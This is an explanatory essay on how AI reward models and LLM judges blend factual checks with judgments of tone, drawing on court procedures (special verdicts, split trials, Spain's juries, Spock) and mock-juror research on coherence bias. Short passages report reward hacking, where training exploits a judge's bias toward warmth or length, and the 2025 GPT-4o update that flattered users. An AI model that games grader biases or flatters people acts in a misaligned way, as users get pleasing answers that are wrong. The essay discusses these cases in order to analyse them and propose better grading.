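# Separating Factual Verification from Normative Judgment in AI Evaluators and Reward Models

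## Model graders, juries and the two questions in a verdict

A model grader is an AI model that scores another model's output. One common kind is the reward model, which developers train, usually on human preferences, to give each answer a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score higher. Another common kind is the LLM judge, a general-purpose large language model that grades or compares answers according to written instructions. Developers use grades from both kinds to measure how good a model is and to train it.

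Model graders usually give a single grade for both whether an answer is true and whether it is good. Courts have similarly long had to decide both what happened and who deserves blame or compensation for it. Lawyers have devised several procedures to keep the second decision from influencing the first, but most model graders have nothing comparable.

A tenant pastes an eviction notice into a chatbot and asks how long they have to respond. The notice allows 10 days. Reply A is warm and well organised but gives the answer as 30 days, while Reply B is curt but correct. A tenant who relies on Reply A may miss the deadline and lose the chance to contest the eviction. A grader can easily check the answer because the correct number is already in the conversation.

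### How a reward model learns from pairs of answers

Training begins with people comparing answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of 40,476 comparisons from NVIDIA. Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and the researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most.

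The reward model then learns to predict such choices. The usual method, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out in full, rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the two replies, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for reply $y$. $P$ is the predicted probability that a person will prefer $y_A$ to $y_B$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is about 2.718, turns the gap between two scores into a probability.

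Suppose a half-trained reward model gives Reply A a score of 1.4 and Reply B a score of 0.4. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is $\sigma(1)$, about 73%. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the reply that people chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. If they chose Reply A, the loss is about 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If they chose Reply B, the loss is about 1.31 and training pushes the scores harder in the opposite direction.

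The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change them. A score of 1.4 therefore does not mean that an answer is true, or even acceptable. The formula also does not include people's reasons for choosing a reply. The loss would be 0.31 whether they chose Reply A because they liked its tone, because they misread the notice, or because they never looked at it. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

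Developers can instead train a model to judge only whether an answer is correct. An outcome reward model learns from answers labeled "correct" or "incorrect" and outputs a probability of correctness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts the question "Does this answer end up correct?" with the broader "How good is this whole answer?", and describes outcome reward models as a niche. They suit mathematics and other tasks where someone can label the result.

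### How an LLM judge receives its instructions

An LLM judge needs no special training. A developer writes a prompt with the instructions, the user's question and one or more replies, and the judge model writes a verdict. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) list the developer's choices: which criteria the judge applies, whether it gets a reference answer, and whether it sees one reply, a pair or a longer list.

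A widely copied prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, instructs the judge to act impartially and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also warns against favouring the longer reply or the one that comes first. The judge writes a short explanation, then picks A, B or a tie. Accuracy is one of the six factors and has no assigned weight. A simpler template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a single whole-number score from 1 to 10 covering helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

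Some prompts do put facts first. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) compares three sets of instructions: choose the better or correct reply, reject a reply for any material error, or check factual support and compliance with the user's instructions before choosing. All three require the judge model to return only the letter A or B, so nobody can see whether a judge given the third set carried out the check. If it picked Reply A, a developer could not tell whether it had misread the notice or had read it correctly and given more weight to the warm tone.

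### How the score steers training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop in plain words. The model in training writes replies to a prompt, the developer's system rates them, and an update makes higher-rated replies more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. In symbols, the standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

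where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$ is the average score of its replies, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far its behaviour has drifted from $\pi_{ref}$, the model as it was before this stage. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

The score normally applies to the whole reply. If Reply A wins because of its kind tone, the update makes all of it more likely, including the incorrect "30 days".

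An LLM judge's verdict can replace $r$, but the reward then includes the judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the reply's true quality, a bias term for things like length and flattery, and random noise. Reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, happens when training increases the bias term. A slight bias toward warm replies might do little harm in a one-off test, but over thousands of updates the model in training can learn to exploit it.

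On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI says its reward signals covered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe and whether users liked them, each with a relative weight. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. Because several things changed at once, we can't isolate the effect of the clicks. But correctness had its own signal, and that did not prevent the flattery once the signals were combined.

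### One number for truth and merit

Wang and colleagues take accuracy seriously in their published instructions to annotators, even though the resulting preferences merge truth with merit. Annotators could search the web to check claims. They had to base their preference first on an overall helpfulness rating that "accounts for all other axes", and then on correctness and completeness. Within that second criterion, following the user's instructions ranked above factual accuracy.

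One of their examples concerns the final of the 2024 European football championship. A reply that names the right winner but the wrong date and city should beat one that names the wrong winner but the right date and city, even though the first contains two errors and the second only one. The annotator has to judge how much each error matters to the person asking. On that reasoning, Reply B should comfortably beat Reply A, since the tenant only wants to know the deadline. But if an annotator misses the error, the final preference looks the same as one from an annotator who caught it and forgave it. The tenant's question would probably never have reached the comparison stage, because the instructions told annotators to flag and skip requests for legal advice. A reward model trained on such data therefore has to extrapolate to questions like this one, where a wrong number can do serious harm.

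Separate ratings of correctness and helpfulness tend to be correlated. In *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier dataset in the same series, the correlation was 0.85. Much of this is surely legitimate, since a correct answer is usually more helpful than a wrong one. Some of it could be a halo effect, in which an overall impression pulls ratings of separate qualities towards each other. The correlation alone doesn't show how much each contributes. LLM judges show signs of a similar problem. Chehbouni and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that these judges often conflate distinct criteria such as fluency and relevance.

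Developers have been moving away from the single preference score. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the model being trained grades answers itself, using rubrics, or lists of criteria for a particular prompt. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) says that a rubric makes the reward "decomposed and auditable".

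That is progress, but training still requires a single number. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method of adding up the points for the criteria a reply meets and dividing by the points available. Suppose a rubric for the tenant's question offers two points for the correct deadline, one for clear organisation and one for a considerate tone. Reply A earns two points for organisation and tone, and Reply B earns two for the deadline alone. Both receive a reward of 0.5, so training favours neither. The paper proposes a statistical method that can break such ties by looking at which criteria a reply passed, but it assumes that all the criteria reflect one shared quality, whereas here the reply with the correct deadline is the one that fails on organisation and tone.

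### The questions inside the tenant's case

A finding of fact answers a question about what is or was the case, and a normative judgment answers one about what is good, permitted, blameworthy or better. Mixed questions fall between these and involve applying a standard to facts. A grader comparing the two replies faces all three kinds of question.

| Question | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
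| What period does the notice set? | Factual | The text of the notice |
| What period does each reply give? | Factual | The text of the replies |
| When did the landlord deliver the notice? | Factual | The notice, or the tenant |
| Does local law allow more time than the notice? | Factual, for a grader | The statute |
| Is Reply A misleading? | Mixed | The two periods, plus a standard for "misleading" |
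| Is Reply B complete enough to be useful? | Mixed | Its contents, plus a view of what a tenant needs |
| Is a curt tone acceptable towards someone who may lose their home? | Normative | A view about how to treat people |
| Could any amount of warmth make up for a wrong deadline? | Normative | A view about what matters more |

In a courtroom, the judge would decide the fourth question as a matter of law, but for a grader it is a fact to look up like any other.

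The law also recognizes mixed questions. In *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018), a bankruptcy case at the US Supreme Court, the mixed question was whether the facts a lower court had found about a buyer and his relationships satisfied the legal test for an "insider" (Justia summary). The Court observed that some mixed questions involve mostly legal work, while others mostly involve weighing the details of one case (opinion on FindLaw).

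### What a jury decides and what a judge decides

In an American jury trial the judge determines the law and the jury decides the facts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Handbook for Trial Jurors*. The jurors, who are ordinary citizens, listen to the evidence and decide which side's account to believe, but they must follow the judge's instructions on the law. The federal courts' website, U.S. Courts, gives the example of a judge who instructs jurors that they can convict only if the defendant knew he or she was committing a crime. The jurors decide whether the evidence shows that knowledge, and if it does not, they must find the defendant not guilty.

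So the jury both finds the facts and applies the judge's standard to them, but it usually announces only a general verdict, such as "guilty" or "liable". Someone who hears "not guilty" cannot tell whether the jurors doubted the defendant's knowledge, disbelieved a witness or acted out of sympathy. A reward model's score of 1.4 and an LLM judge's single letter are opaque in the same way. The developer who writes the rubric has roughly the role of the judge, and the grader has that of the jury. But a grader's scores have wider effects than a verdict, which decides one case, because they shape how a model will answer many later users.

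### Three ways to keep the questions apart

The easiest change is to make the grader answer the factual questions first. It would write down that the notice sets 10 days, that Reply A gives 30 and that Reply B gives 10, and only then compare the replies. Courts do something similar with special verdicts, in which the jury answers factual questions and the judge derives the outcome. People can inspect the written findings, which are fixed before the grader makes its final choice. However, the grader has already read Reply A, so the impression it made, including the reply's warmth, could still affect the findings. The final choice also doesn't have to follow from what the grader wrote.

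Developers can keep the impression a reply makes from influencing the factual check by limiting what the grader sees. They give it the notice and the bare claim "the tenant has 30 days to respond", but not the tone, the layout or the rest of the reply. The grader cannot give credit for warmth it does not see. Some split trials work similarly, with jurors deciding who is liable before they hear how badly the victim was hurt. The risk is that isolating a claim can also remove its qualifications. If Reply A had limited the 30 days to tenants in one city, the bare claim would misstate it, and the grader would mark Reply A down for a claim it did not make.

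A developer can also give the two tasks to different decision-makers, as a court divides work between judge and jury. One model checks facts, another rates tone and usefulness, and a rule combines their results. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Agentic Reward Modeling* because existing reward models may favour style and length over factual correctness. If the rule adds the scores together, enough warmth can still outweigh a false deadline. If it rejects any answer that fails the factual test, one mistake by the fact checker can throw out a good answer. Two models that learned from similar data may also make the same mistakes, which would make separating the tasks less useful than it seems.

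These measures can be used separately. A single grader can run twice, with only the notice and the claim provided on the first pass. Two models can also split the work while both receive all the material. Each measure therefore needs its own test, and one measure's success is weak evidence that the others work.

Which of these procedures, if any, would improve model graders depends partly on what counts as an improvement. A procedure might produce more accurate findings of fact, final grades that follow those findings more closely, or, after training, a model that tells tenants the right deadline more often. The first does not guarantee the other two, because a grader can correctly write down "10 days" and still pick Reply A, which does not help the tenant.

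## How courts keep fact-finding apart from judgment

American civil courts can ask a jury for written findings of fact, try a case in phases, and limit what an appeal court may reconsider. Spain requires its criminal juries to give written findings with reasons. American criminal courts mostly refuse to ask for written findings because they fear that jurors who must reason step by step will lose the freedom to acquit.

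Suppose a tenant falls on a broken stair and sues the landlord. The jury may have to decide whether the stair was already broken, whether the landlord knew, whether the break caused the fall, and how much money would make up for the injury. A general verdict states only the outcome, such as "for the tenant, $40,000" or "for the landlord".

### Written findings in civil trials

Rule 49 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives judges in US federal civil trials two alternatives. One is the special verdict, in which the jury returns only "a special written finding on each issue of fact". In the stair case it would work like this:

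1. The judge writes questions that the jury can answer briefly, such as "Did the landlord know that the stair was broken?", and explains what the jurors need to know to answer them.
2. The jurors answer each question and stop there.
3. The judge applies the law to the answers and enters judgment for one side.

If the law holds landlords liable only for defects they knew about, and the jury answers that this landlord did not know, the landlord wins however badly the tenant was hurt. Lawyers on both sides therefore watch the list of questions closely. If a party doesn't demand a question on an issue before the jury retires, it gives up its right to have the jury decide that issue, and the judge may decide it instead.

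The other alternative is the general verdict with written questions. The jury answers factual questions and also announces who wins, so the judge can compare the answers with the verdict. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure set out how the judge proceeds after that comparison.

| The jury's answers | What the judge does |
|---|---|
| Agree with each other and with the verdict | Enters judgment on the verdict |
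| Agree with each other but conflict with the verdict | Follows the answers, sends the jury back to reconsider, or orders a new trial |
| Conflict with each other, and at least one conflicts with the verdict | Sends the jury back or orders a new trial, and may not enter judgment |

If the jurors write that the landlord did not know about the stair but still find for the tenant, the judge can enter judgment for the landlord based on their written answers. A program could catch the same kind of mismatch between a model grader's written findings and its final choice.

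Written answers also help on appeal. If the trial judge applied the wrong legal rule, the appeal court can see what the jury found and may be able to apply the right rule without a new trial. A general verdict reveals much less about how the jury reached its decision. In *Skidmore v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad* (1948), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reviewed a $30,000 verdict against a railway company and admitted that the verdict gave "no satisfactory information about the jury's findings". The court added that almost every general verdict was at least as obscure. It still upheld the trial judge's refusal to ask for a special verdict, because Rule 49 lets judges choose whether to use one.

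### Trials in two phases

A judge can also split the trial about the stair into two phases. In the first, the jurors hear about the stair and what the landlord knew, but nothing about the tenant's surgeries or lost job. If they find that the landlord is not liable, the case is over. If they find the landlord liable, the same jury or a new one hears the medical evidence and sets the damages.

Rule 42 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets judges order separate trials for convenience, to avoid prejudice, or to save time and money. The jury can still give a general verdict in each phase, so splitting a trial controls which evidence jurors hear before each decision but doesn't reveal how they reached it. Appeals courts rarely overturn a judge's decision on whether to split a trial, because they ask only whether the judge abused that discretion.

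Under the Seventh Amendment, a second jury may not decide again what the first jury has already found, so judges can divide a case between juries only where the issues are separate. Sometimes the issues overlap. If a tenant sues over a fall and the landlord argues that the tenant's back was already injured, the medical evidence bears on both the cause of the injury and the amount of damages, so the first jury needs to hear at least some of it.

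American capital trials have two phases for a different reason. Much of the evidence about the penalty would be unfair or irrelevant when the jury is deciding guilt. The jury therefore decides first whether the defendant is guilty of the capital crime, and hears evidence about the penalty only after a conviction. Prosecutors then present aggravating factors, such as an earlier violent crime, and the defence presents mitigating ones, such as abuse in childhood. However, jurors already know during the guilt phase that a death sentence is possible, because lawyers question them about it during jury selection.

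The penalty phase of a capital trial also separates fact-finding from judgment. In a federal case, the jurors must agree unanimously that the prosecution has proved at least one statutory aggravating factor. They then weigh the aggravating and mitigating factors and decide whether death is justified. *Beyond "Guilty" or "Not Guilty"* (Nepveu, 2003) reports that statutes or court decisions commonly require capital juries to specify such factors on a special form. Oklahoma does so even though its constitution prohibits special verdicts that replace the jury's decision on guilt. An appeal court can check whether the evidence supports each factor on the form. It can do much less to review the weighing, because no rule fixes how much an abusive childhood should count against a second murder.

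### Spain's juries vote on a list of facts

Spain brought back jury trials in 1995 and required written findings from the jury. After hearing from both sides, the judge lists the facts that the prosecution and the defence allege, and nine jurors vote on each one. A fact that hurts the defendant needs seven votes to be declared proved, while a fact that helps needs only five. The jurors then vote on guilt, with seven votes needed to convict and five to acquit. Finally, they briefly explain in writing what evidence persuaded them and why they accepted or rejected particular facts.

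The judge checks this record and sends it back if it has gaps or contradictions. Once the record is in order, the judge writes the judgment, which classifies the crime under the law and sets any sentence. The Spanish jury decides both the facts and guilt, as an American jury does under a general verdict with written questions, but it must also explain its decision.

Those explanations matter on appeal. In 1997 a jury acquitted Mikel Otegi of murdering two Basque police officers. The Basque high court annulled the acquittal and ordered a new trial because the jurors had not explained their verdict adequately. An American court could not have done this, because the constitutional ban on trying someone twice for the same offence makes a jury's acquittal final. Jurors write their reasons after voting, so the reasons they give may not be the ones that led to the verdict, but a reviewing court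 can still compare them with the evidence.

### Facts and law on appeal

American appeals courts read the trial record and the lawyers' arguments but do not hear witnesses. How freely they may disagree with the trial court depends on the kind of question.

Appeal courts decide questions of law afresh. If the trial judge told the jury that landlords must inspect their stairs every week, and no such duty exists, the appeal court corrects the error without giving the judge's opinion any special weight. Findings of fact get much more protection. When a judge has tried a case without a jury, the appeal court must leave the judge's findings alone under Rule 52 unless they are "clearly erroneous", meaning the appeal court is firmly convinced of a mistake. If the evidence reasonably supports two accounts, the trial judge's choice between them stands. A jury's findings are even harder to overturn,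 because the appeal court asks only whether reasonable jurors could have reached them. Mixed questions of law and fact can get either treatment, depending on whether answering them involves mainly legal or factual work.

If the landlord denies receiving the tenant's emails about the stair, and the jury believes the tenant, the appeal court will not reconsider whom to believe. The usual justification is that the jurors watched both testify and the appeal judges did not. This reason for deferring is weaker for model graders, because a second model that reviews a grader's findings usually reads exactly the same text as the grader did.

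### Why American criminal courts resist written questions

If a criminal jury found only facts and left guilt to the judge, this would breach the defendant's right to have the jury decide guilt. The dispute in criminal law is therefore about the general verdict with written questions. In *Reaching a Verdict* (2023), the law professor and psychologist Avani Mehta Sood, like many judges, calls this format a "special verdict". She reserves "true special verdict" for the kind in which the judge derives the outcome.

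Criminal courts dislike written questions to jurors, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit observed in 1982 that there was no absolute rule against them. Nepveu lists many uses, including questions about the acts that make up treason, the quantity of drugs and the presence of a gun. Under *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the jury must also decide facts, other than an earlier conviction, that raise the maximum sentence. Most of these questions concern punishment. Courts are far more reluctant to ask jurors to go through the elements of the crime, the separate things the prosecution must prove, before reaching a verdict.

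The reluctance has a long history. Medieval English courts could imprison jurors and seize their goods for a wrong verdict, so jurors protected themselves by stating the facts and leaving the law to the judges. By the late seventeenth century, as Sood recounts, judges were using these fact-only verdicts to control juries. They did so again in the famous 1884 case of Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a crewmate. Because the public sympathised with the sailors, the court sought to prevent an acquittal by having the jury state only the facts, and the judges then ruled that those facts amounted to murder. The trial judge is said to have written the jury's findings himself.

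The leading American authority is *United States v. Benjamin Spock* (1969), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit. Spock, a well-known paediatrician, and four other opponents of the Vietnam War stood trial for conspiring to help young men evade the draft. Over the defendants' objections, the trial judge gave the jury ten yes-or-no questions as well as the usual choice between guilty and not guilty. The first was whether the defendants had conspired to counsel men to refuse military service, and others covered aiding and abetting, draft documents, and interference with the draft system. The jury convicted four of the five.

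The appeal court held that the questions had prejudiced the defendants. It reasoned that a juror who wanted to acquit could be led "step by step" through answers that each seemed to go against the defendants, and end up voting for a conviction he or she would otherwise have resisted. The government replied that the jurors were supposed to reach a verdict first and answer the questions only if they convicted. The court doubted that jurors would keep to that order, particularly since the trial judge had told them the questions would help explain the issues.

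The court also rejected the argument that, if the questions are proper and the answers are right, jurors should follow logic to a verdict. It said that a criminal jury is the conscience of the community and "must be permitted to look at more than logic". Otherwise, it argued, a judge could order a guilty verdict whenever the evidence was overwhelming, which no American judge may do, although judges can direct verdicts in civil cases. The court set aside all four convictions, ordering judgment for Spock and one other defendant and a new trial for the remaining two. A judge who dissented on other points agreed with the majority about the questions.

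The freedom the court was protecting includes jury nullification, the jury's power to acquit against the law and the evidence. Sood's *What's So Special About General Verdicts?* (2021) explains that this power rests on the finality of acquittals, and that courts generally treat it as a power but not a right. Most courts do not tell jurors about it, and a judge can remove a juror who refuses to follow the law. Sood finds it odd that courts work hard to prevent nullification and then cite it as a reason to avoid written questions.

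*Spock* remains influential in federal criminal law, but its reach is limited. In *Heald v. Mullaney* (1974), the same appeals court restated its view but found that special questions in a state trial had not denied the defendant fundamental fairness. An opinion in *United States v. Manning* (2025), a Ninth Circuit case, repeated the warning about leading jurors to a conviction, according to the citation database Syfert. A footnote acknowledged that some people question whether general verdicts help defendants.

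Few developers would want a grader that could ignore their rubric. But rubric writers make mistakes, as legislators do. If a formula turns a grader's findings straight into a score, a badly written rule will produce bad scores even when every finding is correct. The worry about pure logic in *Spock* applies to that case, though the developer's remedy is probably to fix the rubric.

### Rare acquittals and hidden convictions

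One reply to *Spock* is that it protects deliberate nullification, which seldom happens. Sood cites research describing it as rare, from a large 1966 study of American juries to a 2018 review that calls it "exceedingly rare". Nobody can count it precisely, because juries don't give reasons for general verdicts.

A more serious reply is that general verdicts can also hide convictions the law does not allow. To convict someone of theft, for example, jurors must typically find that the defendant took property, that it belonged to someone else and that the defendant meant to keep it. The prosecution must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt. Jurors who are sure of the first two could convict without discussing the third, and a verdict of "guilty" would not reveal the omission.

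Some evidence suggests that jurors miss elements. Christopher May, a law professor who served on two juries, wrote that the other jurors did not realise that each charge had several elements and that they had to check them all. In a 1976 survey of 116 people called for jury duty, only half understood, after instruction, that the defendant did not have to present evidence of innocence and that the state had to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Some juries list the elements themselves. At the fraud trial of Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, jurors used copies of a checklist that one of them had written, showing what the prosecution had to prove on each count. They convicted her on four of eleven counts. This evidence does not show how often juries convict without proof of an element, but it is reason to take the possibility seriously.

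Appeals are a weak remedy because the appeal court asks whether any rational jury could have found every element of the crime from the evidence. A conviction can therefore stand even if the actual jurors skipped an element.

Civil lawyers have long believed that written questions help defendants. In the stair case, the tenant needs a "yes" to every question about liability, so a single "no" is enough for the landlord to win. Sood suggests that the advantage could be greater in criminal trials, where the prosecution must meet a higher standard of proof and jurors must be unanimous to convict.

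Both sides could be right about different cases. Written questions would probably hurt a sympathetic defendant who is clearly guilty on the evidence, which is how the jury saw the protesters in *Spock*. They would probably help an unsympathetic defendant when the evidence on one element is weak.

### What lawyers, judges and citizens think

Between April 2019 and August 2020, Sood surveyed 1,622 people in ten groups about using special verdicts in criminal trials. In the format the survey described, jurors first say whether the prosecution has proved each element, and those answers determine the verdict. This format is stricter than one in which the answers merely accompany the verdict. Jurors could only nullify under it by giving at least one answer they did not believe.

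| Group | People surveyed | Supported special criminal verdicts | Thought they would favour the defence | Thought they would favour the prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors | 259 | 30% | 51% | 3% |
| Judges | 293 | 31% | 43% | 3% |
| Criminal law professors | 122 | 50% | 38% | 9% |
| Civil litigators | 71 | 51% | 61% | 5% |
| Civil law professors | 90 | 54% | 48% | 10% |
| Lay citizens eligible for jury service | 136 | 60% | 53% | 12% |
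| Private criminal defence lawyers | 260 | 65% | 46% | 9% |
| Criminal science experts | 114 | 68% | 38% | 3% |
| Public defenders | 214 | 68% | 36% | 9% |
| Law students | 63 | 81% | 52% | 0% |

Most of the remaining respondents said the effect would depend on the case. Overall, 49% supported special criminal verdicts and 26% opposed them. On average, seven of the ten groups were in favour, judges and criminal law professors were neutral, and only prosecutors were opposed. Judges and prosecutors were the only groups that on average supported the current system of general verdicts, with 65% and 83% in favour.

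Few prosecutors or judges shared the fear behind *Spock* that special verdicts would lead to more convictions. Among prosecutors, 54% expected more acquittals and 8% expected more convictions. Among judges, 43% expected more acquittals and 5% expected more convictions. The rest expected no change. Prosecutors may dislike special verdicts because they expect to lose more cases with them.

Among public defenders, 68% supported special verdicts, even though 82% supported nullifying acquittals, which special verdicts could make less common. Sood's statistical analysis suggests that people who approved of nullification favoured special verdicts because they were worried about unproven convictions. Across the whole sample, 28% thought such convictions happened often or very often, compared with 8% for nullifying acquittals. Half of respondents expected special verdicts to reduce unproven convictions,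 but 42% expected them to reduce nullifying acquittals too.

Sood recruited volunteers, largely through courts, law offices and professional networks, and found the lay citizens on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They may not represent their professions or the public. About 82% had law degrees, and there were 474 defence lawyers but 259 prosecutors, so the results for each group are more informative than the totals. The predictions also rest on little experience, since about 80% of the trial judges and 85% of the criminal litigators had never or rarely seen a special verdict in a criminal case. The survey shows that many people who work in the system reject the courts' stated reason for general verdicts, but testing their predictions would take experiments.

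### What each device is meant to prevent

A special verdict is meant to stop jurors from misapplying the law, or from ignoring a missing fact because they like one side. A general verdict with written questions still lets the jury decide who wins, and is meant to reveal any contradiction between the jury's findings and its conclusion.

Courts split trials to keep evidence that is relevant to one question from biasing the jury's answer to another. For example, the severity of an injury on a broken stair doesn't show whether the landlord knew the stair was broken, but jurors who have heard about the injury may want somebody to pay. In capital cases, the second phase also lets the defence present parts of the defendant's life history that would have been irrelevant to guilt.

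Spain requires written reasons to prevent arbitrary verdicts that no higher court can examine. Appeals courts defer on facts so that judges who never saw the witnesses don't replace the findings of people who did. They review legal rulings afresh so that the same rule doesn't mean different things in different courtrooms. The general verdict in a criminal trial, which states only guilty or not guilty, is meant to keep a judge from steering reluctant jurors into a conviction.

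## How a preferred outcome changes the facts jurors find

A juror who pities the tenant in the broken-stair case might accept that the landlord did not know about the stair and find for the tenant anyway, or might become convinced that the landlord did know. A special verdict prevents the first, because the judge derives the outcome from the jury's answers. It does much less to prevent the second, because the juror sincerely believes the wrong answer and writes it on the form.

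Psychologists have studied the second route mainly with mock jurors, who decide simulated cases. In these experiments, a preference for one side often changes what the jurors believe happened.

### How a conclusion reshapes the evidence

*A Third View of the Black Box* (Simon, 2004) describes a process called coherence-based reasoning. The facts lead a juror towards a conclusion, but the emerging conclusion also makes the facts that support it look stronger and the facts against it weaker. By the end, the case seems more one-sided than it did at the start.

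Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, tested this by giving students an invented libel case. An investor posts a negative message about a software company, Quest, whose share price then collapses. Quest goes bankrupt and sues. The two sides disagree on six points, three of them factual: whether the message was well founded, whether it caused the collapse, and whether the investor acted out of spite. The others concern law or policy, such as whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not.

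The students rated their agreement with each side's arguments after reading the case and again after giving a verdict. Before reading the case, they had answered similar questions about unrelated people and companies. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −5 (against Quest) to 5 (for Quest). The table shows the average gap between students who eventually sided with Quest and those who sided with the investor.

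| What students thought they were doing | Students analysed | Gap before the case | Gap after reading it | Gap after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting as judge, but delaying the decision | 47 | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Memorising the arguments | 120 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Acting as judge, waiting for more information, or preparing to explain the case | 157 | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

Roughly three-quarters or more of the widening came before the verdict, so the students were not simply justifying a decision they had already announced. The widening happened even when they thought they were taking a memory test and nobody had mentioned a decision. The students split almost evenly on the verdict, yet about nine in ten felt at least moderately confident in their own.

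Some of this shift is reasonable, because a student who thinks the message was well founded has some reason to doubt that the investor acted out of spite. But the truth of the message has no bearing on whether the internet resembles a newspaper, yet in the first experiment students' opinions on all six points moved towards the side they ended up choosing. These included both questions of fact and questions of law, which courts take care to separate.

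A better test of cause and effect is to change one piece of evidence and see what happens to the rest. Simon, Stenstrom and Read (2015), in *The Coherence Effect*, asked 538 people to judge a man accused of murdering a security guard. An eyewitness who identified him was either "absolutely certain" or "not certain at all". The man was found guilty by 61% of people given the certain witness and 35% of those given the uncertain one. This difference is unsurprising, since a confident witness may deserve more weight.

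However, the witness's confidence also changed how people read unrelated evidence. The defendant's alibi was that a manager at his firm saw him collecting his child from a swimming event about 40 minutes after the killing, and the drive there normally took 45 minutes. The witness's confidence had no bearing on how long the drive took, yet agreement with the facts pointing to innocence, including the alibi, fell from 1.05 to 0.19 on a scale from −5 to 5. People were in effect counting the witness twice, once directly and once through the extra weight they gave to other evidence that fitted the witness's story.

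In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read (2023) stress that this way of thinking usually serves people well because it lets them reach a clear conclusion from many conflicting clues. It goes wrong when people consider irrelevant information or give some information too much weight. Simon and Read use the same process to explain the halo effect.

### Evidence that arrives after a side has taken the lead

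Jurors hear evidence piece by piece, so they may start to favour one side long before the trial ends. They can then distort each new piece of evidence to favour that side, a bias called predecisional distortion. The American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) describes two experiments in which Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo of Cornell University tested for this bias.

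Participants first watched a 20-minute video, made for real jurors in Wisconsin, that warned them against "hasty opinions or conclusions". They then worked through the background, opening arguments and witness statements, marking as they went which side each piece of evidence favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards and how confident they were that it would win. Of the 248 students, 75% showed some distortion of the evidence towards the side they already favoured. Among 148 prospective jurors at a Wisconsin courthouse, 85% did, and their distortion was about twice as large. In both groups, people distorted the evidence more when they were more confident in the verdict they were leaning towards.

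Repeatedly naming the leading side might itself encourage people to take sides. The libel experiments reduce this concern, because students' ratings shifted just as much when they rated the arguments before anyone asked which side they favored.

If the bias builds up in this way, the order of the evidence matters. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Modeling the incoherence of coherence based reasoning* (2016) describes a kind of rolling confirmation bias, in which jurors treat early evidence fairly neutrally and become less neutral as their confidence grows. In the stair case, a juror may read the landlord's repair records as a cover-up after hearing from a convincing tenant, but as proof of care if the records come first. Carlson and Russo recommend delaying any overall judgment as long as possible. They also cite unpublished evidence that people distort evidence much less when they know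 about the bias.

### Sympathy and wished-for outcomes

In the murder case, the preference came from a piece of evidence, but it can also come from a feeling unrelated to the evidence. Simon, Stenstrom and Read asked other participants to decide whether a student had cheated in an exam. Some of them also read that a speeding driver had killed her younger brother four months earlier. In that group, 30% decided that she had cheated, compared with 48% of those who did not read about her brother.

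The sympathetic group also drew different conclusions from the same facts. Debbie had crouched over her papers during the exam. The supervisor thought she was hiding notes, while Debbie blamed an old back injury. Across several disputes like this one, average agreement with interpretations that favoured her rose from 0.06 to 0.84, again on a scale from −5 to 5.

The headline figures probably overstate the effect. The researchers excluded 47 people from the sympathetic group, nearly all because they believed that a tragedy makes a student more likely to cheat. Of these people, 62% found Debbie guilty, so adding them back raises the group's rate from 30% to about 36%, still well below 48%. Excluding them makes sense for isolating the effect of sympathy, since they saw the brother's death as evidence that Debbie cheated. But a court or university can't screen out decision-makers who reason that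 way.

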